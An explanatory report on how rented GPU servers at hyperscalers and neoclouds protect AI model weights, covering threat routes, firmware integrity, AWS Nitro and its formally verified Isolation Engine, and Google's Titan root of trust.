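# Custom hyperscaler security hardware and commodity servers at GPU neoclouds

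## Who can reach model weights on a rented server

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. They are stored as ordinary files, so they can be copied. A copy works as well as the original, and the owner cannot revoke it. Many of the largest AI developers train and run their models on cloud companies' servers. The cloud company keeps the servers running, and the customer, or tenant, loads its own software and weights onto them.

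Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, here Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. They protect rented servers with chips and cards they design themselves. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) named four giants among them: CoreWeave (by far the largest), Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius. Neoclouds depend more than hyperscalers do on NVIDIA and on original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), the firms such as Supermicro and Dell that sell finished servers.

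Most of the leading AI developers now rent from neoclouds. CoreWeave (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic in April and said that nine of the ten leading model providers use its platform. The Decoder's *Coreweave signs multi-year cloud deal with Anthropic to power Claude* lists CoreWeave's $11.9 billion contract with OpenAI and its expanded $21 billion contract with Meta. Meta has also signed with Nebius (2026), for up to about $27 billion over five years. Anthropic has a $35 billion deal with Lambda for a Texas data centre, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). eNCA's *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026) reports that Anthropic also has a $45 billion deal with the London company Nscale.

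Hyperscalers are also customers of neoclouds. Microsoft agreed to rent tens of thousands of GPUs from Lambda (2025). Crusoe (2026) builds whole campuses for Oracle and Microsoft and separately runs Crusoe Cloud. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* lists Microsoft as the owner of the chips at one of these campuses, so Crusoe's choice of server hardware presumably matters little there, though it does matter for Crusoe Cloud.

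### Inside an eight-GPU server

A common machine for this work holds eight GPUs. The parts below are from NVIDIA's user guide for the DGX B300 (2025). OEM versions are much like it. For example, the eight-GPU machine in Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions* has the same GPUs, eight built-in cluster network cards and two BlueField-3 cards.

| Part | In the DGX B300 | Bearing on the weights |
|---|---|---|
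| GPUs | 8, with 2.3 TB of memory in all | Hold readable weights whenever the model trains or runs |
| Main processors and memory | 2 Intel Xeons, 2 TB of memory | Hold readable weights during loading and saving |
| Boot flash | Small memory chips on the boards | Holds no weights, but its code runs before the operating system |
| Local disks | 2 boot drives; 8 self-encrypting cache drives of 3.84 TB each | May hold stored copies |
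| Cluster network cards | 8, at up to 800 Gb/s each | Carry pieces of a model between servers |
| Storage and management network cards | 2 BlueField-3 cards | Carry weights in and out |
| Baseboard management controller | 1, with its own 1 Gb/s port | Controls the whole machine |

The main processors and their memory make up the host, the part of the server where the tenant's software runs. Boot flash holds firmware, low-level software that runs before or beneath the operating system. Network cards, drives and GPUs have their own firmware.

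The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server board. Administrators can use it to turn the server on or off, open a remote console, attach a remote disk image, change the boot order and install new firmware. It works independently of the operating system, even when the server is shut down, according to an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2023). CISA and the NSA wrote joint guidance on BMCs, and the NSA's technical director for cybersecurity called BMC firmware "highly privileged" and warned that attackers could use it to control a server while bypassing ordinary security tools. NVIDIA has said of its own DGX H100 that BMCs run third-party firmware, often outside normal monitoring, and that an intruder there can be difficult or impossible to detect.

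BlueField is an offload card, a card with its own processor that takes over networking, storage or control from the host. NVIDIA sells it as a data processing unit (DPU). AWS designed its Nitro cards for itself, and they do a similar job.

### Where the weights are readable

Developers usually keep weights in networked storage. A server fetches them over the frontend network, the ordinary Ethernet network that also connects to the internet, and they pass through the host's memory into the GPUs. Encryption can protect the weights on disk and on the network, but they must be decrypted somewhere inside the machine for the GPU to compute with them. Self-encrypting drives help against a thief who pulls a disk out of the rack, but not against software on a running server that has already unlocked the drives.

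An inference service, which uses a finished model to answer requests, keeps the complete weights in GPU memory for as long as it runs. Training needs several times as much memory as the weights alone, so a large job spreads the model over many servers, which exchange pieces over a second, faster backend network. The job also periodically saves a full copy of the model, called a checkpoint, to storage. An intruder on one training server may get only part of the model, but one who reaches an inference server or the checkpoint storage can get all of it.

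The whole of it is not very large. Take a model of one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. That is 10¹² bytes, or 1 TB, which fits in the GPU memory of a single DGX B300 and also in the 1.44 TB that NVIDIA lists for the older DGX B200. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, and a link of 100 Gb/s carries 10¹¹ bits a second, so the model leaves in

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹¹ = 80 seconds.

That link speed is realistic. Patel and Nishball advised neoclouds to give each server two 100 Gb/s frontend connections, and called NVIDIA's usual two 200 Gb/s connections overkill. Real transfers would run somewhat slower, and a model with two bytes per parameter would take twice as long. But even the BMC's 1 Gb/s port could in principle carry the terabyte in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours, and a cautious thief who used a thousandth of the 100 Gb/s link would finish within a day. An alarm that someone reads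 the next morning comes too late in all of these cases, so the defence has to either stop people from reaching the weights or put a hard limit on outgoing traffic.

### Virtual machines and bare metal

Cloud companies rent servers in two forms. In the first, a hypervisor divides one server into isolated virtual machines. A tenant may be administrator inside its own virtual machine, but the hypervisor controls the tenant's access to most of the hardware. Strangers may share the server, which can expose them to attacks from each other. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan et al., 2019) cites attacks that exploit flaws in the hypervisor and others that infer another tenant's secrets from side effects such as timing.

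A bare-metal tenant rents a whole server with no provider hypervisor, usually with full administrator rights. No other customers share the machine, and the tenant has one less piece of the provider's software to trust. According to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), frontier labs rent bare-metal clusters and generally give the operator no more than read-only access to the operator's own systems.

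However, bare metal also removes the hypervisor's restraints on the tenant. An administrator on bare metal can send commands straight to the devices, including attempts to rewrite their firmware. The DGX B300 guide gives commands for changing the BMC's network address as an administrator on the host, and they include no BMC password. Signature checks offer some protection, since the DGX B300 refuses unsigned firmware images, but they do not help against a bug in firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A provider that rents out bare metal therefore has to assume that any tenant may attack the machine from inside, and has to put its safeguards somewhere other than the host.

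### Five routes to the weights

Another tenant can get in through the hypervisor on a shared server, or through the networks, storage and management systems that tenants still share on bare metal. In tests between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues found BMC networks open to tenants and storage servers that did not enforce access rules correctly. Those faults exposed metadata about other customers. At one provider, a combination of faults let the testers run code in the environment of a second tenant, which they also controlled.

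An earlier tenant may have altered a server's firmware, and reinstalling the operating system won't undo that because it rewrites only the disks. Changes can also persist on a BlueField card, which has its own operating system and storage. Nanos and colleagues note that a provider who recycles a server with such a card is also recycling a second computer. A later tenant may also be able to read whatever an earlier one left in memory or on disk. Erasing local disks can take hours, and Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues observe that customers of existing bare-metal clouds have to trust the provider to do it.

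The provider's staff need access to servers to repair and update them, and they can use the same access to reach a tenant's data. On one cluster in the 2026 tests, a single key belonging to the provider gave passwordless administrator access to every host. A dishonest employee could misuse such a key, and so could an outsider who stole it. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues assume that a provider will divide duties so that no single insider can both alter the firmware and falsify the record of what it should be. It is reasonable to ask this of a provider, but a customer has little way to check that it is done.

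Outsiders can try to reach the weights through the management network, which connects the BMCs and which tenants should never reach. An attacker who controls a BMC can switch off security features, alter data on attached storage and spread malicious code to other machines, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. NVIDIA recommends a dedicated, firewalled network for the BMC port. CISA has confirmed that attackers exploited a login-bypass flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used BMC firmware, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability*.

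Last, someone may tamper with the server before delivery. Its boards, chips and firmware come from many companies and pass through factories, integrators and warehouses. Even major cloud providers often have to install firmware whose source code they cannot see, as Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues point out. The manufacturer's signature shows who released the firmware, but not whether someone planted anything in it before it was signed. This is probably the least convenient way to steal a particular company's weights, since the attacker must get an implant into the right machines and then get data out of them, but it is also the hardest for a customer to rule out.

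### Six protections

Published security levels for model weights grade a developer's whole defence by the strongest attacker it can withstand. The six protections below concern only the rented server and its operator, and they apply in the same way to AWS and to the smallest neocloud.

1. Firmware integrity. Each device should run only firmware that the provider has approved. The usual method is secure boot, in which each stage of start-up checks the next before running it. Such a chain needs a first link that nothing else checks. This is the root of trust, the component whose correctness everyone has to assume. Firmware integrity is the main answer to earlier tenants and to some tampering before delivery.

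2. A contained BMC. Tenants should have no path to the BMC, either from inside the host or over the network, and an intruder who does take control of one should not be able to move on to the next server or quietly rewrite the firmware of this one.

3. Network and storage rules enforced outside the tenant's reach. A firewall in the host's operating system is worth little when the tenant can switch it off. The rules have to run in a hypervisor, in the network switches or on an offload card that the host cannot control. BlueField can do this, though only with the right settings. Patel and Nishball advised neoclouds in 2024 to leave BlueField out, since another 54-core processor cost less and bare-metal customers did not need network virtualization. As a matter of cost that was sensible, but a provider that follows the advice has to enforce its rules in the switches instead.

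4. No staff access. The strong form of this protection is a system with no account, tool or port through which an employee could read a tenant's memory or disks. A policy that forbids staff to look, with logs to catch those who do, is weaker. Given the 80 seconds above, the log may record a theft that is already complete.

5. Encryption keys kept off the host processor. If a separate chip or card holds the keys for disks and network traffic, an intruder on the host may be able to read data while the server is running but cannot carry the keys away and decrypt stored copies later. The weights in GPU memory remain exposed. Covering those takes confidential computing, a set of processor and GPU features that protect data in use from the machine's operator.

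6. Evidence that a customer can check. Attestation is signed evidence from hardware of what firmware and software a machine is running. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues separate it from validation, which establishes only that a trusted party signed the code: an old version with a known hole passes validation, whereas attestation shows the customer exactly which version is there.

Their own system, Bolted, shows how attestation can work. A newly allocated server stays in an isolated "airlock" network while a security chip on its board signs fingerprints of the start-up software. The tenant's own service compares these with a list of approved values, and only a server that passes receives the keys to the tenant's disks and network. The check added about 25% to the preparation time, for a total of roughly three minutes. Bolted could not cover the firmware of GPUs and network cards because in 2019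 those parts had no standard way to prove their state to an outsider. For any part without such proof, the customer must trust the provider's claim that the other five protections are in place.

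## How AWS Nitro separates control of a server from the customer's processor

On a conventional virtualized server, the provider's management software shares the main processors with the tenants' virtual machines. AWS's server rental service, EC2, began this way. Each server ran a privileged virtual machine called Dom0, which contained the device drivers and control software that the other virtual machines depended on, so anyone who broke into Dom0 was close to having access to everything on the server. AWS moved Dom0's functions one at a time onto separate cards and eliminated Dom0 with the C5 servers of 2017, according to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*. AWS has used the resulting design, the Nitro System, for every kind of server it has added to EC2 since the start of 2018 (AWS, 2024). Outsiders know Nitro mostly from AWS's white paper and its engineers' articles, though the security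 firm NCC Group reviewed the architecture in 2023.

A Nitro server consists of a main board and one or more Nitro Cards. The tenant's software runs on the main board, whose host processors may be from Intel, AMD or AWS's own Graviton line. The Nitro Cards are offload cards with processors designed by Annapurna Labs, a chip company that Amazon bought in 2015. They sit in the same case as the main board, share its power supply and connect to it over PCIe, the standard link for devices inside a server. All of the server's network, storage and control connections to the outside world end at a card. A private network inside the case joins the cards to each other and to the BMC, if the server has one, so Nitro changes who can reach the BMC without removing it.

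### Starting the server

The main card, the Nitro Controller, starts first and checks everything else. Its own start-up begins in boot ROM, code that the factory fixes in the chip. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the process, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The boot ROM verifies the early firmware in the Controller's flash memory and takes measurements of it, meaning cryptographic fingerprints that change if the code changes.
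2. A trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip, holds keys that are usable only if the fingerprints show no change.
3. With those keys the Controller decrypts the data it needs to continue. The firmware for the rest of the server is on an encrypted drive attached to the Controller, and the TPM and secure boot together protect that drive's key.
4. The Controller checks the BIOS (the first code that the main processors run), the BMC's firmware and all other system firmware. Meanwhile a chip on the main board, the Nitro Security Chip, controls the physical reset pins of the main processors and the BMC and keeps them from running at all.
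5. The Controller instructs the Security Chip to release them, and they start with the firmware that the Controller has just checked.

If the fingerprints in step 2 are wrong, the data stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service before any customer can use it.

The startup order matters because in many commodity servers the BMC starts as soon as the machine has power, well before the main processors, and an altered BMC can interfere with later checks. On a Nitro server, the BMC can't run until a separate computer, the Controller, has examined its firmware. A previous tenant who had somehow altered the BIOS or the BMC would have to get the change past the Controller at the next restart.

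AWS could not patch a bug in boot ROM on machines already in its data centres, so it applied formal methods (mathematical proof about code) to its early boot code. AWS can use signed updates to replace the critical firmware that runs later on the cards while customers' work continues. This helps when someone finds a vulnerability, but it also means that tenants depend on the people and systems at AWS that can sign an update.

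### Guarding firmware while a tenant has the machine

Starting a server with clean firmware offers limited protection if the tenant can rewrite that firmware later. Write commands reach the flash chips over slow internal connections such as SPI and I²C, and the Nitro Security Chip intercepts every operation on those connections. The Controller controls the chip, so any change to the main board's firmware has to go through the Controller.

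The separation matters most on bare metal, where the Security Chip must enforce it without a hypervisor. AWS states that the main processors cannot update firmware in this mode. This restriction is stronger than the signature check on a machine like the DGX B300, because the tenant cannot install even an old, validly signed image.

The Security Chip also sits on the fast connection between the main processors and the BMC, and AWS firewalls that connection on production servers. Apart from that connection, the BMC is reachable only through the private network inside the case, and the Controller is the only gateway between the server and the AWS systems that manage it. An intruder who took over one BMC would still have to get through the Controller to reach another server. On a commodity server, the strength of that barrier depends on the provider's management network.

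With these two safeguards, AWS can rent out bare metal to strangers and still take the machine back in a known state, so the hypervisor is optional. AWS even rents out whole Mac minis this way, each connected by Thunderbolt to a Nitro Controller in the same enclosure.

### Cards that hold the keys

The Controller has one subordinate card for the customer's private network within AWS (its virtual private cloud, or VPC), one for networked storage from Elastic Block Store (EBS), and one for disks inside the server. An EBS volume looks like a local disk to the customer, but its data are stored on other machines. The cards encrypt and decrypt the traffic in dedicated circuits, so the host's processors don't have to.

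The encryption keys exist in plaintext only in the Nitro cards' volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. AWS states that neither its operators nor code on the host can read the keys there. An intruder on the host therefore can't copy the keys and later decrypt a stolen checkpoint.

According to AWS's user documentation, each disk inside the server has its own encryption key, which the hardware generates and then destroys when the customer stops or gives up the server. Destroying a key takes almost no time, unlike erasing a disk, and leaves only unreadable data for the next tenant. Customers can't turn this encryption off or supply their own key, so they have to trust AWS to destroy the key.

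As of the 2024 white paper, the three most recent versions of the VPC card also encrypted traffic between servers automatically, provided both ends had a compatible card. Traffic to an older server lacked this encryption, so a customer who needed it would have had to encrypt in software.

Because the network functions run on a card, an administrator on the host can't switch off AWS's network rules. But if an attacker has taken over the tenant's own software and the tenant's rules allow connections to the internet, the VPC card will send the weights out like any other data.

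### A hypervisor with very little in it

When AWS divides a server into virtual machines, the Controller loads the Nitro Hypervisor onto the main board. To do this, the Controller appears to the board as a read-only boot drive holding a known-good copy of the code. The Nitro Hypervisor is a cut-down hypervisor derived from KVM, which is built into Linux. It starts and stops virtual machines on command, divides up memory and processor time, and assigns devices.

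AWS made the Nitro hypervisor more secure partly by leaving out the networking stack, general-purpose file system, drivers for peripheral devices and any shell in which an administrator could type commands. An attacker therefore cannot get in through a bug in a network driver, for example. An attacker who found another way to run code in the hypervisor would have few tools there and no direct path to AWS's network. The absence of a shell also underlies AWS's promise that its staff cannot log in to these servers.

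The hypervisor can be this small because the cards handle the remaining work. Each card can present itself as many separate PCIe devices, called "virtual functions", and the hypervisor assigns one to each virtual machine. Data then moves between the virtual machine and the card without passing through the hypervisor.

A serious bug in the hypervisor's memory isolation code could still let one virtual machine read another's memory, including any model weights, even if the hypervisor can't send data anywhere. AWS's later work on formal proof addresses this risk.

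### Passive communication

In normal operation, the parts of a Nitro server that manage it never initiate communication. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller on a private channel and returns results, while the Controller waits for commands from EC2's control plane, the set of AWS services that create, change and delete customers' servers. On bare metal, where there is no hypervisor, the Controller starts, stops and resets the machine through its connection to the BMC and through the Security Chip.

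In Nitro, the control plane collects even usage statistics and logs by polling the Controller, rather than having the server send them.

Misbehaviour is easier to recognise on a Nitro Controller's management network than on a server that makes many legitimate outgoing connections, where a monitoring system has to pick out the one that malware is making. Any outgoing connection on the management network points to a bug or an intrusion, and AWS has designed EC2 to block it and alert its operators. An attacker who broke out of the host would face this restriction at the cards, and again when trying to move from the cards to the rest of AWS.

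The Controller still has to accept messages that could be malicious. Each service in the control plane has to authenticate itself and may call only the functions it needs, and the Controller logs every call. AWS has also proved that, for any input, the code that parses incoming messages has no memory-safety errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. This removes a common way of breaking into a network service, but an attacker with a stolen credential could still call the functions that credential permits.

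This rule protects AWS's management systems, and through them the other customers. It does not restrict the tenant's own traffic, which goes through the VPC card under rules the tenant sets.

### Attaching a storage volume

Suppose a developer keeps a checkpoint on an encrypted EBS volume and wants to attach the volume to a running server. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* goes through the steps.

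1. The developer sends a request called AttachVolume. AWS checks who is asking and whether they have permission. Several separate services then handle the request, each with limited access to the Controller.
2. The EC2 control plane reserves a virtual function on the EBS card, or a whole physical one for bare metal. The EBS control plane supplies the location of the data and an encrypted copy of the volume's data key.
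3. That copy goes to AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which holds the only key that can decrypt it. KMS does so only if the developer also has permission to use that key and has recently authorised its use. The Nitro System has no standing right to it.
4. KMS encrypts the data key again, this time with a public key that belongs to the one server in question, and sends it through an encrypted connection. The data key now has two layers of encryption around it.
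5. Only the Nitro Card in that server has the matching private key. The card decrypts the data key and keeps it in volatile memory for as long as the volume is attached and in use.
6. The new disk appears. For a virtual machine, the Controller instructs the hypervisor to assign the device, and the hypervisor signals the virtual machine that someone has plugged in a disk. On bare metal, the card sends that signal straight to the host's processor.

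From then on, the card encrypts every block before sending it to the storage servers. A thief who copied the volume from those servers would get only encrypted data, and one who intercepted the message in step 4 could not use it on another machine. But a thief who had the developer's credentials, including permission to use the KMS key, could ask AWS to attach the volume to their own server, and the Nitro card there would decrypt the data as designed.

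Step 4 also requires trusting the EBS control plane, which sends KMS the server's public key. AWS doesn't explain in this account how KMS would detect a false key. AWS presumably has checks for this, but customers can't see them.

A developer who wants less exposure to AWS's storage systems can add a file system on the host that encrypts data before they reach the card. However, the key to this second layer of encryption is then in the host's memory, where an intruder could steal it.

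### What Nitro covers on a GPU server

On a virtualized server, the Nitro Hypervisor assigns the GPUs to a virtual machine, much as it assigns storage and network devices. Nitro's disk encryption ends at the Nitro card, so the model weights are readable in the host's memory and in the GPUs.

AWS argues that data on its accelerators is safe because only the tenant can access it. AWSInsider (2024) reports AWS as saying that its bar on employee access extends to data sent to accelerators, including its P4 and P5 GPU servers and Trainium, AWS's own AI chip. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) likewise tells customers that the design protects confidentiality across AI accelerators, and lists keeping model weights from operators among its aims. AWS's argument depends on there being no other route to the data, whereas encrypting GPU memory would offer some protection even if someone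 found one.

Some traffic between GPUs never passes through a Nitro Card, so the cards can neither encrypt nor filter it. This is the case in AWS's largest NVIDIA machines, the P7 UltraServers, which became generally available on 1 December 2026. *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026) describes them as including NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, each of which joins 72 GPUs through NVLink, NVIDIA's own fast connection between GPUs. When a model is spread over these GPUs, they exchange pieces of it, or the results of their calculations, directly over NVLink. The exposure is probably modest as long as one tenant has all 72 GPUs, since the traffic stays inside one machine. If several tenants shared the machine, their separation on NVLink would depend on NVIDIA's hardware and on how AWS had configured it.

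Between machines, GPU traffic does go through Nitro. It uses the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), AWS's network interface for large clusters, which in the P7 machines runs on the new seventh-generation Nitro card. That card carries up to 1.6 terabits a second, as Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reports. AiSeek's *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026) gives 115.2 terabits a second for a whole UltraServer, which works out at

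115.2 ÷ 72 = 1.6 terabits a second per GPU,

the full capacity of one such card for each GPU. So AWS has evidently not had to give up its own cards to get the speed that AI clusters need. Whether the automatic encryption applies to this traffic is less clear. The white paper promises it for "all VPC traffic" between compatible cards and does not mention EFA in that passage. A customer that sends pieces of a model between servers should ask.

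Public sources also leave unclear whether Nitro protects GPU firmware. AWS describes the Controller as managing the firmware of all the server's components, which may include the GPUs. But its description of the Security Chip mentions flash memory only on the main board and the Nitro Cards. A tenant sends commands to its assigned GPU over PCIe, and NVIDIA's own signature checks may be the main protection against a malicious firmware update sent that way. If so, AWS and a neocloud would be relying on much the same protection.

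### The Nitro Isolation Engine

In June 2026 AWS released the Nitro Isolation Engine, an addition to the hypervisor that deals with the memory problem. It is a small program that only keeps virtual machines apart. It became generally available with AWS's Graviton5 servers, the M9g and M9gd. *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut* (Wheatley, 2026) reported their 10 June release.

The idea behind the engine goes back to 1981, when the computer scientist John Rushby proposed the "separation kernel", a minimal component that enforces isolation and leaves all other decisions to the software around it. The Nitro Hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and how to share the processor among them, but it can no longer access them directly. It has to request every operation that touches a tenant's data, and the engine checks each request before carrying it out.

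*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes an engine that sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the processor's "stage two" translation tables. These tables map the memory addresses that a virtual machine uses to real locations in the server's memory. A virtual machine can't reach a location that is missing from its table, so the engine controls isolation through these tables.

AWS then proved theorems about the engine's code. Testing can cover only some of the states a program might be in, while a proof covers all of them, provided that the mathematical description of the program is right. AWS used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software that lets people construct a long proof and mechanically checks each step. The descriptions and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and 330,000 by the release. They establish four properties, which Amazon Science's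 *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains:

- Confidentiality and integrity: a virtual machine's private data do not reach anyone without authorisation, and nobody without authorisation can change them.
- Functional correctness: each operation does what its specification requires.
- No runtime errors: the code never stops because of an internal error.
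- Memory safety: the code never reads or writes outside the memory it should be using.

AWS's engineers obtain the last three together. They wrote the engine in a restricted form of the Rust programming language and gave each operation a contract listing what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. The proof shows that whenever the first conditions hold, the operation finishes and the second conditions hold too. For example, a virtual processor may request to be switched on. It must already be on to make the request, so the contract requires an "already on" error and no other change anywhere in the system. Even this trivial case takes a long formal specification, which helps explain the 330,000 lines.

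Confidentiality needs a different sort of theorem, known as noninterference. Write *s* ≈ *t* when an observer cannot tell two states of the system, *s* and *t*, apart. The theorem requires that

if *s* ≈ *t*, then step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*)

for every step that the system can take. Amazon Science illustrates this with two machines that each have a public and a private register. Say that both public registers contain 0, while the private ones contain 0 and 1. An observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. Now both run the instruction "if the private register is 1, set the public register to 1". Afterwards one public register contains 0 and the other 1, so the observer has learned the secret and the program fails the test. The real theorem also has to allow for information that a virtual machine is permitted to release, since a virtual machine that revealed nothing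 at all could not even make a request.

The engine has been proved to always scrub a virtual machine's memory before anyone else can use it, so the next tenant won't find model weights that a previous tenant left in the host's memory.

### Limits of the proof

The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan's announcement in December 2025 referred to correct behaviour "for all operations", but later accounts are narrower. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi limits the result to the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. A 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues adds power management, some utility calls and part of the handling of memory and instruction faults. It lists the management of PCI devices and virtual interrupt controllers as future work.

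The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler translates the code correctly and that the processor behaves as its specification describes. The 2026 article *Isabelle/HOL* describes a specification of the Graviton5 architecture as one of the proof's foundations. A flaw in the chip that let one program infer another's secrets from timing could break isolation without contradicting any theorem. AWS relies on other measures against such flaws, and AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a policy of limiting how far customers share critical hardware. The theorems also do not cover stolen credentials or mistakes in the control plane.

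AWS calls this the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. That seems fair as a claim about deployment, though the approach has precedents. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) had already split KVM into a small core and a set of untrusted services, and proved security properties of the whole by verifying the core. For now, a customer must also accept AWS's report of its own proof. Saidi wrote at the release that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. If it does, outsiders could run the checker themselves, which would be much better evidence than AWS's statement.

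### No GPU or Trainium server yet

AWS has announced the Isolation Engine only for servers with Graviton5 processors, and not for any GPU or Trainium server as of early December 2026. The announcement can't cover the P7 UltraServers, because their main processors are NVIDIA's Vera chips. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) covers new Graviton5 servers and a new Trainium system announced on the same day, but mentions no such protection for Trainium. In November AWS also launched Nitro Sandboxes, which give each container (a packaged application) its own small virtual machine but cannot pass a GPU through to it, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026).

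Extending the engine to GPU servers would also require extending its proof. The proof depends on the Graviton5 specification, so at least some of it would have to be redone for a server with different processors. Vera and Graviton both use Arm instructions, which should help, but Intel and AMD processors handle virtual machines differently. GPUs also attach to a server as PCI devices, which the proof does not yet cover. This is a serious omission for AI work, because a GPU can read and write the host's memory directly, and the software that assigns the GPU must also restrict which memory it can access.

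The missing proof may matter less to a large AI developer, because a customer that rents all the GPUs in a server shares it with no other tenants, and the engine's most obvious benefit is isolation between tenants. The engine would still protect the customer's memory from a compromised hypervisor. Until AWS extends the engine to GPU servers, customers on them rely for that protection on the Nitro Hypervisor's small size and AWS's testing.

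## Google Titan and Titanium, Microsoft Cerberus and Azure Boost

AWS's Nitro parts both guard a server's firmware and run its network and storage. Google and Microsoft give these jobs to separately named parts. Google's Titan chip checks firmware, while offload cards and processors called Titanium handle networking, storage and encryption. Google also uses "Titanium" for the whole architecture, including Titan, which makes it harder to tell which of these parts a given GPU server has. Microsoft's Cerberus checks firmware, and its Azure Boost takes over networking and storage work from the host.

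Google has described Titan in enough detail for an outsider to follow each step. It has given less detail about the Titanium cards, and Microsoft has given even less about Azure Boost.

### Titan's position on the board

Titan is a low-power microcontroller with its own processor, memory, random number generator and encryption circuits. Google designed the first version in 2014. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) is an early public account of how Titan works.

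A processor normally starts by reading boot firmware from a flash chip over the slow SPI connection. Google splits that connection and puts Titan in the middle, so every byte of the firmware has to pass through it. The device on the other side may be the chipset that serves the main processors, the BMC, a network card or an AI accelerator. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) gives the order of events when the power comes on:

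1. Titan holds the processor in reset and runs its own boot ROM.
2. A self-test checks Titan's memory for tampering.
3. The boot ROM verifies the signature on Titan's firmware, mixes that firmware's identity into the chip's keys and loads it.
4. Titan's firmware verifies the signature on the server's boot firmware. The processor cannot read the flash until this check succeeds.
5. Titan releases the processor, which runs the firmware that Titan has just checked.
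6. That firmware loads further software and can send fingerprints of it to Titan.

Google calls the result first-instruction integrity because the company can identify the boot firmware and operating system from the first instruction that runs. McCune and Altherr (2017), in *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement*, define the first instruction as the first data a device loads from rewritable storage. This data can load before the BIOS. Some processors start by loading microcode patches, which correct how the chip carries out instructions, and Titan checks those too.

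A TPM typically sits beside the boot path, an arrangement McCune and Altherr compare to a sidecar. It can't stop altered firmware from running and can only withhold keys afterwards. Titan sits in the path and can put the whole board back into reset at any time. Boot Guard, a feature of Intel processors, checks firmware before it runs, but it doesn't check the firmware of the BMC or network cards. Google can use Titan and Boot Guard together. An attacker then has to defeat both, and a dishonest employee at Google or Intel could defeat only their own company's mechanism.

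SPI's designers did not plan for a chip in the middle, so Google had to run the connection more slowly, which lengthens start-up. Google also keeps two copies of the firmware so that it can update one while the other is in use, which roughly doubles the flash memory needed. On network cards, the delay left little margin before the card had to respond to the server. The wiring to the reset circuits departed even further from existing board designs. A cloud company that buys finished servers would find the chip hard to add, since it needs its own connections to the flash and the reset lines.

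### Releasing a machine's credential

Titan can block firmware versions that Google has revoked, to keep out old firmware that is validly signed but flawed. Google also guards against such firmware by making a machine's identity depend on the software it starts.

Each machine in Google's fleet has a machine credential, which consists of a private key and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Machines check each other's certificates before they exchange traffic, so a machine without a usable credential can't join in. Google stores the credential on disk in sealed form. This means that Titan controls the key that decrypts it, and uses that key only if the machine has started the right software. Google Cloud (2024) describes how it seals a credential:

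1. Google's automation starts a software update and tells the credential service which versions to expect.
2. The credential service asks Titan for a sealing key tied to those versions.
3. The service compares the policy attached to that key with the versions it was expecting. If they match, it issues a certified credential.
4. The service encrypts the credential with the sealing key, and the machine keeps the encrypted copy on its disk.

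At every later start, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control. Titan measures the boot firmware, which measures the kernel or hypervisor, which measures the programs above it. The operating system gets the credential only if all the measurements match the policy. Without it, the machine cannot authenticate itself to the rest of the fleet, and Google's systems send it no work until an automated repair has fixed it.

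When a machine uses its credential, that shows what it booted, which Google calls implicit attestation. This works well for a fleet because a bad machine loses access without anyone having to notice. But the evidence goes to Google's own systems, so a tenant can't use this mechanism to check the firmware under its model weights directly and has to trust Google's report.

Google's threat model also includes an attacker who puts a device on the connection between the processor and Titan to capture the decrypted credential after a successful start. This attack requires physical access to the server, so the risk comes mainly from data-centre staff and the supply chain. Google's longer-term solution is a root of trust inside the processor's package, based on the open design Caliptra.

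### Recovering from a firmware bug

Suppose researchers find a vulnerability in the kernel on Google's machines. Google releases a patched version, gives every machine a new credential that only the patched version can unseal, and revokes the old credentials. Any machine still running the old kernel is cut off from the fleet, even if an attacker has made it report a successful update. The same procedure works for boot firmware.

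A bug in Titan's own firmware is harder, since Titan does the checking. Google's solution is a set of keys that depend on the version number. Write *K*ᵥ for the key that belongs to version *v* on a particular chip. Titan's hardware lets firmware of version *X* obtain

*K*ᵥ only if *v* ≤ *X*.

If version 7 has a serious flaw, Google releases version 8 and seals new credentials with *K*₈. Chips running version 8 can still read older secrets because they can also obtain *K*₇. A chip running version 7 cannot obtain *K*₈, so an attacker who rolls a chip back to version 7 cannot read the new credentials. Secrets that Google sealed with *K*₇ and has not replaced would still be at risk.

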